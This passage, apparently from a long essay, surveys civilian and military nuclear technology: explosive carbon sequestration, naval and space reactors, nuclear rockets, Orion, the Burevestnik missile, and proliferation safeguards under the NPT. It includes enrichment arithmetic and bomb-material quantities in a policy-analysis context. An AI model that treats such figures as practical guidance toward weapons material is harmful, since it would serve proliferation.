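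Depth is a worse problem, because the depth needed to contain an explosion grows roughly with the cube root of its yield. Haverly's would have to lie almost 60 kilometres down, and the deepest hole ever drilled reaches 12. The plan also relies on ocean currents to carry the powder away, so the seabed would have to break open, and some of the radioactivity would escape with the rock. If even 1 percent of the energy came from fission, the fission yield would be 810 megatons, about four times that of all the open-air tests in history, though Haverly calls the extra radiation "just a drop in the bucket". The basalt would trap part of the radioactivity, but nobody knows how much.

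By November 2025 Haverly had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and written a more careful version with two colleagues there. Haverly, Kim and Li (2025), in *Thermonuclear Explosions for Large-Scale Carbon Sequestration*, replace the single giant blast with many smaller ones totalling 369 megatons a year. Each would be fully contained, about 1.3 kilometres down, and dredgers would then lift out the powder. Haverly and colleagues estimate the cost at $0.68 per ton of carbon dioxide, far below that of any existing removal method, and present the plan as a "Plan B" that deserves study.

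The new version avoids the worst faults of the old one, but its numbers are hard to believe. Its 369 megatons would have to crush 60 billion tons of rock a year, using about 7 kilowatt-hours per ton. Haverly's first paper allowed 22, and the second requires a much finer powder. The budget for explosives, $1.62 million a year, covers only the fusion fuel and omits the rest of the devices and the cost of guarding them. To keep the radioactivity negligible, the plan relies on shielding and on explosives with no fission trigger, a kind nobody has ever built.

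Haverly and colleagues expect a blast to shake the ground about as much as an earthquake of magnitude below 4. But at Astrakhan, Soviet explosions of 8.5 kilotons, less than a hundredth the size of a megaton blast, registered magnitude 5.2. Engineers there kept the yields small and set off the explosions minutes apart for fear of damaging the city.

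## What nuclear propulsion achieved, at sea and in space

Nuclear explosives found few civilian customers, but nuclear engines have had steady buyers since 1955, nearly all of them navies. Because a submarine's reactor is military equipment, civilians have mostly benefited indirectly, through power stations based on its design.

### Why navies wanted reactors

Most nuclear ships use a pressurised-water reactor. Pumps push water through the core at such high pressure that it gets very hot without boiling. The hot water runs through thin metal tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. The steam spins a turbine, which turns the propeller and generates electricity. The water in the core also slows the neutrons down, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235.

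A kilogram of uranium-235, fully split, releases as much heat as about 1,900 tons of oil. A reactor also needs no air, which mattered even more to submariners because it lets a submarine stay underwater until its crew runs out of food. Second World War submarines ran on diesel engines at the surface and on batteries below it, and the batteries lasted about an hour at full speed or a day or two at very low speed.

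The long endurance of nuclear propulsion is very valuable to operators who cannot refuel or must not be seen, and navies were the richest customers of that kind. Cargo ships gain much less from it because they call at ports that sell oil.

### From the *Nautilus* to Shippingport

Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, developed two designs side by side. Alvin Weinberg's team at Oak Ridge had suggested using water in the first. Touran (2020) writes in *Nuclear Reactor Development History* that they did so because neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the reactor can be small, and because sailors already understood pumps and steam. The second used liquid sodium, which carries heat very well and can be moved silently by electromagnetic pumps.

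Rickover skipped the usual small pilot plant. His engineers built a full-size prototype inside a section of hull in Idaho while a Connecticut shipyard was already building the submarine, the *Nautilus*. He once made the Idaho team move a coffee maker out of the hull because the real submarine would not have one there. The prototype reached full power in 1953, and the *Nautilus* crossed the North Pole under the ice in August 1958.

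The Navy installed the sodium reactor in the submarine *Seawolf*. The steam equipment leaked, and repairs were difficult because sodium becomes highly radioactive in a reactor and reacts violently with water. Rickover called such plants "expensive to build, complex to operate". The Navy replaced *Seawolf*'s reactor with a water-cooled one and has used pressurised water in all its nuclear submarines since.

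The naval reactor did what the US Navy wanted. *Brief Summary* (Hildebrandt, 2021), a set of slides by a veteran of the programme, credits Rickover's caution about design with keeping early problems from harming the mission. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. The Soviet navy, hurrying to catch up, had several. In July 1961 a cooling pipe failed on the submarine K-19, and eight of the men who improvised a repair died of radiation sickness within weeks. Whether the success of nuclear propulsion was good depends largely on whether nuclear deterrence is justified, since the most important nuclear submarines carry nuclear missiles. International inspectors also do not track the submarines' uranium fuel on board, which matters for the spread of weapons.

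After Eisenhower's government stopped work on a reactor for an aircraft carrier, Rickover's team turned the design into a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. According to Hildebrandt, they removed the naval features, and the government declassified the rest of the design and published thousands of technical reports. The station reached full power in December 1957.

Touran puts Shippingport's capital cost at about ten times that of an equivalent fossil-fuel plant. But the engineers learned a great deal, including that uranium oxide, a ceramic, survives in hot water where uranium metal quickly fails. Most power reactors now use oxide fuel. Ten New England electricity companies then built a similar plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, for 23 percent less than they had expected, and larger orders followed.

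### Cowan's lock-in argument

More than four in five of the world's power reactors now use ordinary water, called light water to distinguish it from heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium. The economist Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water dominates because of its early use in submarines, and that the world may have settled on a worse reactor as a result. This is lock-in, in which an early design persists because experience and investment have built up around it.

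The argument draws on a theory about technologies that improve with use. Cowan cites an estimate that finishing the first plant of a type cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and finishing the second cut it by another 4 percent. Suppose a rival design would be 5 percent cheaper if the same number of plants of each had been built. If the established design's first plant cost 100, its third costs 84.5, while the rival's first costs 95. Every buyer sensibly chooses the established design, and its lead grows as more plants are built, even though all the buyers would have been better off if the early ones had chosen the rival.

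Uncertainty makes this worse. Cowan compares the buyers to a gambler at a slot machine with several arms, each with unknown odds. A gambler who has won a few times on one arm will tend to stay with it, and may never learn that another pays better.

In Cowan's history, the Navy was the first to back light-water reactors, and it backed them heavily. By the end of 1960 it had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Westinghouse and General Electric, which had developed the Navy's reactors, then sold light-water power stations. From 1963 they offered some at a fixed price and absorbed any overrun. One such plant, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, was supposed to supply electricity for 60 percent less than the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. Utilities rushed to order before they had much operating experience to go on. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run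 for a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average new order was for 926.

Britain and France had started with a different design, using graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to carry away the heat. American policy mattered as much as experience in Europe's move to light water. Under a 1958 agreement, the United States supplied Euratom, the European nuclear agency, with enriched uranium and aid that Hildebrandt puts at half of Euratom's budget for research and construction. When Europeans began to abandon their own reactors for light water, American utilities took this as a sign that their own choice had been a good one.

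Cowan's account of how light-water reactors came to dominate is persuasive, and Hildebrandt, who spent a career in the industry, largely agrees. Hildebrandt's slides attribute their dominance to American policy, financial help and a more mature technology, "not a search for the most economical, most reliable or safest concept".

The premise that light water was *inferior* is much weaker. Cowan relied partly on figures up to 1987, in which Canada's heavy-water reactors spent more of their time producing power than light-water reactors did. But he concedes in his notes that the figures ignore differences in regulation, and that light water looks much better if each country counts once. American light-water reactors produced under 60 percent of their possible output for much of the 1980s, but have produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s without a change of basic design. Bad management,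 and the time operators spent adapting to new safety rules, therefore explain much of the early gap.

Light water also looked like a reasonable choice at the time. Cowan quotes 1954 estimates that put the cost of a unit of electricity at 6.4 tenths of a cent from a boiling-water reactor and 6.8 from a pressurised-water one. The other two designs came out at 6.5 and 10.3, and the engineer who compiled the figures thought that even the widest difference might be within the margin of error. Several rival designs did badly once built. Hildebrandt's list of American demonstration plants includes a sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor at Hallam, Nebraska, which lasted about a year, while the light-water plant at Rowe ran for more than thirty. In Britain, a gas-cooled station begun at Dungeness in 1965 produced no electricity until 1983.

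Cowan could fairly reply that rivals failed because nobody had given them the Navy's money and patience, and that some light-water plants failed quickly too. But this reply makes the claim of inferiority almost impossible to check. Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have produced the greatest net benefit if it had been the sole survivor, which nobody can observe. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who have criticised lock-in arguments generally, argued in 1995 that an outcome is a real economic failure only if people could have known about a better one and reached it at acceptable cost.

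Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, instead blames Milton Shaw for the neglect of the alternatives. Shaw, a protégé of Rickover, directed the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor development, and from about 1968 he committed the whole programme to a sodium-cooled reactor that would make more fuel than it used. He ended work on other designs and much of the safety research. Rofer, who worked in a reactor division that Shaw's decision abolished, thinks the lost safety research might have prevented the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. That is speculative, because the operators at Three Mile Island throttled a working cooling system. But if Rofer is right about the programme, light water's lead was not yet secure in the late 1960s, and one official's decision helped to secure it.

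The naval programme probably decided which type of reactor most of the world uses, but the world probably didn't lose much by it. The main European rival, the gas-cooled reactor, also had military origins. The British built Calder Hall, their first gas-cooled station, mainly to make plutonium for bombs.

### Merchant ships and icebreakers

Four countries have tried to run cargo ships on reactors.

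| Ship | Country | Years under nuclear power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Savannah* | United States | 1962–1970 | Worked well, needed large subsidies |
| *Otto Hahn* | West Germany | 1968–1979 | Carried ore reliably, then converted to diesel |
| *Mutsu* | Japan | 1974, then 1990–1992 | Leaked radiation on its first run |
| *Sevmorput* | Soviet Union, later Russia | From 1988 | Worked mostly in the Arctic |

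Eisenhower proposed the *Savannah* as an advertisement for peaceful atomic energy. It was a handsome ship with cabins for sixty passengers, but it was a bad freighter. The sleek hull made loading slow, the crew was larger than usual and needed special training, and the government paid about $2 million a year more than for a comparable oil-burning ship. Its owners retired it just before the oil crisis of 1973. At 1974 oil prices, its running costs would have been about the same as an ordinary ship's, not counting the cost of building and dismantling the reactor.

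The *Mutsu* did more harm to the idea of civilian nuclear ships. In September 1974 its reactor shielding let neutrons through during a test at sea. The crew tried to block the leak with boiled rice mixed with boron, which absorbs neutrons. Although the leak was small, fishermen refused to let the ship back into port, and it drifted for about six weeks. Port access was still a problem in 2020, when Touran noted that most international ports in effect barred the one nuclear merchant ship then operating.

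Nuclear icebreakers have done far better. The Soviet *Lenin* entered service in 1959, the *Arktika* became the first surface ship to reach the North Pole in 1977, and Russia is still building nuclear icebreakers for its northern sea route. Icebreakers have a problem similar to that of submarines, because a diesel ship of the same power would burn around a hundred tons of oil a day along a coast with few places to refuel.

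The *Lenin* also had two serious accidents. In 1965 workers drained the cooling water from one of its three reactors before taking out the spent fuel, and some of the fuel melted. Two years later a cooling pipe leaked, and the crew did so much damage breaking through the shielding with sledgehammers that engineers replaced all three reactors. The Soviet government dumped the old ones in the Kara Sea.

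Nuclear merchant ships therefore worked technically but failed commercially. Icebreakers are the only civilian vessels for which a reactor's endurance is plainly useful, and their value depends on how much one wants year-round Arctic shipping. The Soviet and Russian states have funded them largely for strategic reasons, so the accounts can't be used to tell whether a private owner could run them at a profit.

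### Rockets that heat hydrogen

In space, nuclear propulsion is attractive for its speed as well as its endurance. A rocket accelerates by expelling propellant, and its change in speed is Δ*v* = *v* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *v* is the exhaust speed, *m*₀ the starting mass and *m*₁ the mass once the propellant is gone. At the same temperature, light molecules leave faster than heavy ones. A chemical rocket that burns hydrogen with oxygen expels mostly steam, while a nuclear thermal rocket heats pure hydrogen in a reactor and expels it through a nozzle. Hydrogen molecules have one-ninth the mass of water molecules, so the exhaust is about twice as fast even though the reactor is cooler than a chemical flame.

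Orrerie's *Nuclear Thermal and Electric Propulsion* gives a performance figure for the American design equivalent to an exhaust speed of about 8.1 kilometres a second, compared with 4.4 for the best chemical engines. A rocket must gain roughly 4 kilometres a second to leave Earth orbit for Mars. To gain that much speed, a chemical rocket must be about 60 percent propellant and a nuclear one about 39 percent.

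The United States tested nuclear rocket engines between 1955 and 1973 in a programme called Rover and its offshoot NERVA. The Air Force first wanted an engine for long-range missiles, but chemical rockets proved good enough, and NASA took over its role. Early reactors broke up from vibration and ejected pieces of their cores through the nozzle, but later ones worked. In 1968 a reactor called Phoebus-2A ran for 12 minutes at about 4,100 megawatts, more heat than most power-station reactors produce, with a peak thrust of 930 kilonewtons. An engine tested in 1969 started 28 times.

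These tests released radioactive exhaust over the Nevada desert. In the Kiwi-TNT test of January 1965, engineers deliberately let a reactor run out of control until it blew apart, to learn what would happen if a rocket fell into the sea.

NERVA met its engineers' goals but never flew. Congress and President Nixon had lost interest in sending people to Mars, and no other planned mission needed the engine.

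### Orion

Unlike other nuclear engines, Project Orion's could have done a warhead's work, because it ran on a supply of nuclear bombs. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, had the basic idea, and a team at General Atomic in San Diego worked on it from 1958 to 1965. The ship would drop a small nuclear explosive behind it every second or so. Each explosion would turn a slab of material into a jet of hot gas, which would strike a thick metal plate at the back of the ship, and huge shock absorbers would soften each jolt. In principle, this engine could combine high thrust with a very fast exhaust, which no other engine could do. In 1959 the team flew a one-metre model to a height of about 56 metres with six charges of ordinary explosive.

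The physicist Freeman Dyson, who took a year's leave from Princeton to join, hoped to visit the moons of Saturn. Later histories usually report that he estimated the fallout from each ground launch would cause between 0.1 and 1 fatal cancers.

Later data suggest a much higher number for ordinary fission explosives. The United Nations committee on radiation has estimated that open-air weapons tests, which released about 189 megatons by fission, will have given the world's population some 7 million person-sieverts by 2200. (A person-sievert is one sievert spread over any number of people.) At the usual assumption of a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that dose would cause 350,000 deaths, or nearly two for every kiloton. A launch that released 100 kilotons by fission in the atmosphere would then kill nearly 200 people. Orion's designers hoped for much cleaner explosives, which nobody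 had built.

Even Dyson's lower figure is morally awkward. A bridge builder can also predict that a project will kill a worker or two, but the workers know the risk and are paid for it. Orion's victims could have been anyone in any country, and no one would ever have known who they were.

Dyson explained why Orion ended in a 1965 article for *Science*. He blamed the Defense Department for seeing no military need for it, NASA's leaders for committing themselves to chemical rockets, supporters of the 1963 test ban for making its flights illegal, and scientists in general for taking little interest. The Air Force had tried to create a military need by proposing an Orion battleship with hundreds of warheads, which reportedly appalled President Kennedy. Dyson came round to supporting the test ban, and he later saw the ship as inherently filthy, which seems right. A ground launch would have been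 indefensible, and a launch from orbit would still have meant sending hundreds of bombs up on ordinary rockets, which sometimes explode.

### Reactors in orbit

The United States has put one reactor into space, SNAP-10A, which ran for 43 days in 1965 until an electrical fault shut it down. The Soviet Union launched more than thirty, most of them to power satellites that tracked American warships by radar. The radar needed a low orbit, where air drag on large solar panels would have brought the satellites down.

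When a satellite's work was over, a small rocket was supposed to push the reactor into a higher orbit, where it would stay for centuries while its radioactivity faded. This failed on Kosmos 954, and on 24 January 1978 the satellite broke up over northern Canada and scattered debris along a path about 600 kilometres long. Canadian and American teams searched through the Arctic winter. They found fragments, one of them radioactive enough to kill someone who held it for a few hours, but recovered only about 0.1 percent of the reactor's fuel. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

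Soviet engineers then changed the design so that the core would separate and burn up high in the atmosphere. Another reactor fell into the South Atlantic in 1983, and the launches ended in 1988. These reactors achieved almost nothing for civilians, and they exposed people in a country that had no say in their use.

Science has gained much more from radioisotope generators, which are simpler and don't propel anything. They turn the heat of decaying plutonium-238 into electricity without a chain reaction, and have kept the two Voyager probes working since 1977.

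### DRACO and Space Reactor-1

In January 2023, NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced plans to revive the nuclear rocket. Their project, DRACO, would fly a nuclear thermal engine as soon as 2027. DARPA (2023) described the engine as a descendant of NERVA, with less enriched fuel that would be easier to handle. NASA promised up to $300 million, and the Space Force was to provide the launch.

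The public learned of DRACO's cancellation from NASA's budget request in May 2025. The Space Review's *Making a new case for space nuclear power* reports the reasons given by DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry. SpaceX had made launches so much cheaper that saving propellant was no longer worth the enormous development cost, testing the engine on the ground would have required expensive new facilities, and a different kind of nuclear propulsion looked better in the long run. Breaking Defense's *DARPA's DRACO nuclear propulsion project roars no more* (2025) reports the same judgement about cost.

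In nuclear electric propulsion, a reactor makes electricity, which strips electrons from the atoms of a gas such as xenon, and an electric field then pushes the charged atoms out. The exhaust is several times faster than NERVA's, but there is so little of it that a 12-kilowatt thruster pushes about as hard as an egg resting on your hand.

NASA has chosen nuclear electric propulsion for Space Reactor-1 Freedom, which it plans to launch towards Mars in December 2028. NASA's *Space Reactor-1 Freedom* describes a craft of about 12 tons with a 20-kilowatt reactor and a 12-kilowatt thruster. One such thruster would add roughly 4 metres a second to the craft's speed each day. The craft will carry three small helicopters to Mars, and NASA wants to apply what it learns to a reactor for a base on the Moon, where the night lasts two weeks.

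Jspace News' *SR-1 Freedom review settles a shorter reactor boom* (2026) says that an October review fixed how far the reactor will sit from the rest of the craft, but that engineers have yet to decide its power output, how many radiators it will have and how long it will run. Ground controllers will start the reactor only after the craft has left Earth orbit. Waiting until then is the right lesson to draw from Kosmos 954, because fresh uranium is only mildly radioactive and the dangerous fission products build up once a reactor is running.

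The flight plan also shows that this mission has little need for a reactor. The operators will shut the reactor down after a first trial, and solar arrays will power the cruise to Mars. The main body of the craft generates 48 kilowatts, more than twice the reactor's planned output. A good reactor would be valuable farther from the Sun, where solar power is much weaker. Sunlight at Jupiter is about a twenty-fifth as strong as it is at Earth.

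A 2025 study quoted in The Space Review put American spending on space reactors and nuclear rockets at nearly $20 billion in constant dollars, with little to show for it. Bhavya Lal, a former NASA official who co-wrote the study, blamed a lack of missions that required the technology, rather than the physics or the funding. A small demonstration flight is a sensible response. Nearly seventy years after the first ground tests, nuclear propulsion for spacecraft has been shown to work only on a test stand, though it may be useful beyond Mars.

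### Missiles with reactors

Engineers have also developed nuclear propulsion for weapons. From 1957 to 1964, physicists at Livermore worked on Project Pluto, a cruise missile powered by a nuclear ramjet. The missile's own speed would force air into the engine, where a reactor would heat the air and drive it out of the back. The missile would have flown low over the ground at about three times the speed of sound, dropping one hydrogen bomb after another. Its reactor had almost no shielding because there was no crew to protect, and people underneath would have been exposed to the noise and radiation as well as the bombs.

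In May 1964 a full-size engine ran in Nevada for about five minutes at over 500 megawatts. The Pentagon cancelled the project weeks later because ballistic missiles could already reach the Soviet Union faster and nobody had found a safe place for a test flight. The United States had also cancelled a nuclear-powered bomber in 1961, after more than ten years of work and about a billion dollars.

Russia has revived the idea with a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, which President Vladimir Putin announced in 2018. The following year an explosion on the White Sea coast killed five Russian nuclear specialists, and American officials linked it to the recovery of one of these missiles from the seabed. When Putin claimed a successful test in 2023, many Western experts were sceptical, according to the Associated Press's *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin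 says* (2023).

The doubts have since faded. On 21 October 2025 Russia launched a Burevestnik missile from an Arctic island, and its top general said it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (Brumfiel and Jin, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology think they have worked out how it flies. One analyst told Brumfiel and Jin that the missile was "almost certainly a terrible idea" but not an impossible one. In August 2026 both of Russia's missile-tracking aircraft were at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya. An observer quoted in The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) thought this might mean another test.

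Russia's ballistic missiles can already destroy any city in the United States. The Burevestnik's extra range might let it fly around American defences, but this adds little because Russia's existing warheads would overwhelm those defences anyway. Any test of the missile can also release radioactivity, even when it works as intended.

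## Whether civilian nuclear technology can be kept apart from weapons

In early 1946 the American government asked a small committee how the world could use atomic energy without an arms race. David Lilienthal, head of a public electricity corporation in Tennessee, chaired it, and Oppenheimer shaped much of its thinking. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, judged civilian and military atomic energy to be largely interchangeable, because a country developing nuclear power takes most of the same steps as one developing bombs.

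The Acheson–Lilienthal report argues that "an army of inspectors roaming the earth" could not enforce a complete ban on atomic energy. It proposed instead that an international authority should own the dangerous parts of the industry, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and leave the rest to national governments. Inspectors would not have to guess motives, because a national enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its purpose. The United States put a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, with penalties that no veto could block. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected it. Governments have built their own plants ever since, and the world has relied on treaties and inspectors to keep civilian and military uses apart.

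### Where the two overlap

Enrichment is the closest link between civilian nuclear technology and weapons. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The standard formula gives each kilogram of uranium a value *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), where *x* is the fraction of uranium-235. The work is the total value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in. Making a kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. About 150 of those units go into the 21 kilograms of 5 percent uranium that the plant produces on the way, so nearly 80 percent of the work is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station. Published estimates are usually between two-thirds and three-quarters, depending on the assumptions about the waste.

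A large power reactor needs roughly 120,000 units of enrichment a year. The centrifuges that supply it could be rearranged to make about 620 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in a year. The IAEA assumes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for a first bomb, so this would be enough for about twenty bombs.

The same reactor also leaves more than 200 kilograms of plutonium a year in its spent fuel, and the IAEA's figure for a bomb is 8 kilograms. This plutonium is awkward to use because power stations leave fuel in the reactor for years, and some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 gives off neutrons by itself, which can start the chain reaction too early. A crude bomb might then yield only a kiloton or so, which could still destroy the centre of a city. In 1962 American scientists exploded a device made with plutonium they described as reactor-grade,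 though the government has never published its exact composition. A country also needs a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and a power station can run without one.

Civilian and weapons programmes also share people and suppliers. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. He went home with centrifuge designs and a list of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan used these to build its bomb, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

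### Explosives with a peaceful label

The 1963 test ban left underground explosions legal as long as no debris crossed a border, so both superpowers could keep using them to excavate and fracture rock. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967. All other members promise not to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", because the negotiators thought nobody could tell a peaceful device from a bomb. In return, Article V promised that the nuclear states would offer other members peaceful explosions at a price that excluded research costs. Egypt and Thailand considered canal projects, but no explosion took place under Article V.

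India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the United States had provided heavy water for it. Indian officials put the yield at 12 kilotons, but many outsiders think it was nearer 8.

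India's claim that its 1974 test was peaceful was legally arguable. Its contract with Canada required only that the reactor be used peacefully, and the United States and the Soviet Union were still running nuclear explosion programmes they called peaceful. But the Canadian government had told India in 1971 that it would treat any nuclear explosion as a breach. The test also showed India's scientists that their implosion worked, which is what a weapon designer needs to know. India never used a nuclear device for digging or mining. Raja Ramanna, who had led the 1974 team, admitted in 1997 that the test "was not all that peaceful", and India described its next tests, in 1998, as weapons tests.

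Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on rules for sales. Since then, hardly any government has accepted at face value a new country's claim that its nuclear explosion was "peaceful". Even a sincere peaceful intention cannot separate the two kinds of explosive, because a successful test always produces results that would help a bomb maker.

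In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Either could have evaded the limit by calling a larger test peaceful, so their 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions set the same ceiling for each civilian explosion. It allowed groups of explosions totalling up to 1,500 kilotons if instruments could measure each one separately, and it let the other side send observers to the larger groups. The treaty came into force in 1990, two years after the last Soviet peaceful explosion.

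The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion. China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but accepted a clause that lets members consider allowing them ten years after the treaty takes effect. Every member would have to agree, and the new rules would have to prevent any military benefit. India's experience suggests that no rules could do that. The treaty has not taken effect because it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires, including those of the United States, China and India. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

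### Article IV and the inspectors

The NPT takes the opposite approach to reactors and fuel plants. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article III obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts civilian material. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, install cameras and seals, and return regularly. They cannot stop a government from taking the material, but they aim to notice soon enough for other governments to react.

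Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty work badly in two situations. The first is when a country works on enrichment at sites it has not declared, as Iraq did before the 1991 Gulf War while inspectors visited its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test for traces of nuclear material. The second situation is when a country leaves the treaty, which Article X allows at three months' notice. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

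Since Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, governments disagree about whether its right to peaceful nuclear energy covers them. American presidents have tried to stop the spread of both. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), George W. Bush asked the main suppliers in 2004 to refuse the technology to countries that did not already have it, but the suppliers could not agree. The Obama administration then tried to write similar conditions into some of its agreements with individual countries.

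### Do power stations lead to bombs?

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek the bomb. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, a dataset he also used in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*. He found that countries with more of this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one. Even training scientists and supplying research reactors had an effect. Fuhrmann argues that such help makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to build one.

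Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, asked a narrower question in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He counted only power reactors that were running or under construction, leaving out research reactors and agreements that led to nothing. For every country in every year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it had such a reactor and whether it started to pursue nuclear weapons.

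| Country's situation that year | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| Power reactor running | 0.17% | 592 |
| No reactor running or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| Reactor running or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |

Rich industrial countries are more likely to have both reactors and the means to build a bomb, which could explain why the last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann. Miller therefore controlled for wealth, industry and threats from other states in nine statistical models. In seven of them, countries with energy programmes had slightly lower odds of seeking the bomb, and the effect was not clearly different from zero in any of the nine. In the model that controlled for wealth and industry, a reactor running or under construction multiplied the odds by 1.4, while industrial capacity multiplied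 them by 7.2. Among countries that tried to get the bomb, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without.

The percentages are based on only 15 new weapons programmes, four of them in countries with a reactor running or under construction. A simple calculation from those counts puts the odds of starting a programme at about 2.5 times as high with a reactor, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 8. Miller acknowledges the small number of cases but replies that most of his estimates are small and negative, which is not what a strong link would produce. That is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but the effect could still be moderate.

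Miller's explanation for the weak link is political. Power stations attract attention. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated the weapons programmes of countries with reactors 15 percent of the time, and those of countries without them 52 percent of the time. Countries that sought the bomb while they had reactors faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years, against 9 percent for those without. Reactors also make sanctions more damaging. At a meeting in 1977 most Taiwanese officials thought they had to accept American demands, because nuclear power would soon supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. In the 1940s Sweden planned to get plutonium for bombs as a by-product of its power programme, but it dropped the idea after coming to depend on American technology.

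The two findings are more compatible than they look, because Fuhrmann's measure includes the research reactor and foreign training that led to India's bomb, while Miller's leaves them out. A power station that burns imported fuel is a poor route to a bomb, but the skills and smaller facilities around it can be a good one. Miller also concedes that India, Pakistan and South Africa used their energy programmes to justify the plants that made their bomb material. The restraint he describes depends on suppliers being willing to cut customers off, and American companies had less to withhold by 2017, when their exports accounted for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide.

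### What the weapons states get from their power stations

Fuhrmann and Miller ask whether civilian technology helps new states get the bomb. States that already have it can also depend on a civilian industry to maintain their arsenals. France chose graphite-gas designs for its first power reactors partly because they made good weapons plutonium, and Miller reports that it used the reactors for both electricity and weapons. In December 2020 President Emmanuel Macron told workers at a reactor forge in Le Creusot that without civil nuclear power there would be no military nuclear power, and vice versa. In 2024 the French government announced that the Civaux power station would irradiate lithium to make tritium for warheads. The Watts Bar power station in Tennessee has done the same for American warheads since 2003.

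In Britain, the military nuclear programme depends on the civilian one mostly for skilled people. Rolls-Royce builds the reactors for the navy's submarines and has designed a small civilian one. In 2017 it argued publicly that a civilian programme would help the Ministry of Defence by widening the pool of trained staff and suppliers. Phil Johnstone and Andy Stirling, researchers at the University of Sussex, have argued that the military's need for these people and suppliers explains why British governments kept supporting new nuclear power when other low-carbon electricity was getting cheaper.

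Governments may have supported civilian nuclear power partly to sustain their weapons programs, but they also wanted steady power and lower emissions, and it is hard to say how much each reason counted. The military can manage without much civilian help if it pays enough. Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons and no nuclear power stations, and the United States kept building submarine reactors through decades when its utilities ordered almost no new plants. A civilian industry does make an arsenal cheaper to keep, but part of the cost of the weapons can then end up in household electricity bills.

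### Fuel for submarines

The usual safeguards agreement has a gap for non-explosive military uses. Paragraph 14 lets a country without nuclear weapons take material out of safeguards to fuel a naval reactor. The drafters added the paragraph in the early 1970s, when some European governments were interested in nuclear ships. No country had used it when Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS partnership in 2021.

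Under AUKUS, Australia is to buy American submarines in the 2030s and later build its own. Each reactor holds enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs, and inspectors would be unable to check the fuel for about thirty years. The partners say the reactors will arrive sealed and never need new fuel, and that Australia will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess the fuel. To divert the uranium to weapons, Australia would have to cut open a very expensive submarine and build a chemical plant to extract the uranium from the fuel, while two close allies watched.

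Australia is therefore unlikely to cheat, but the next country to use the clause might. Brazil is developing a nuclear submarine with fuel from its own enrichment plant, and has begun talks with the IAEA about special arrangements. In 2018 Iran told the agency that it planned to develop naval reactors. In November 2025 the United States announced that it had given South Korea approval to build nuclear-powered submarines, and promised to work on finding fuel for them. Each of these governments can point to AUKUS and ask for the same treatment.

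The gap could be much narrower. French submarines run on uranium enriched to about the level of power-station fuel, so a country that diverted some would still have to enrich it much further for a weapon. Inspectors could also weigh and seal the fuel before it goes into a submarine and check it when it comes out. The American and British navies do not want such fuel because it takes up more room or needs replacing more often.

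### Iran and the treaty in 2026

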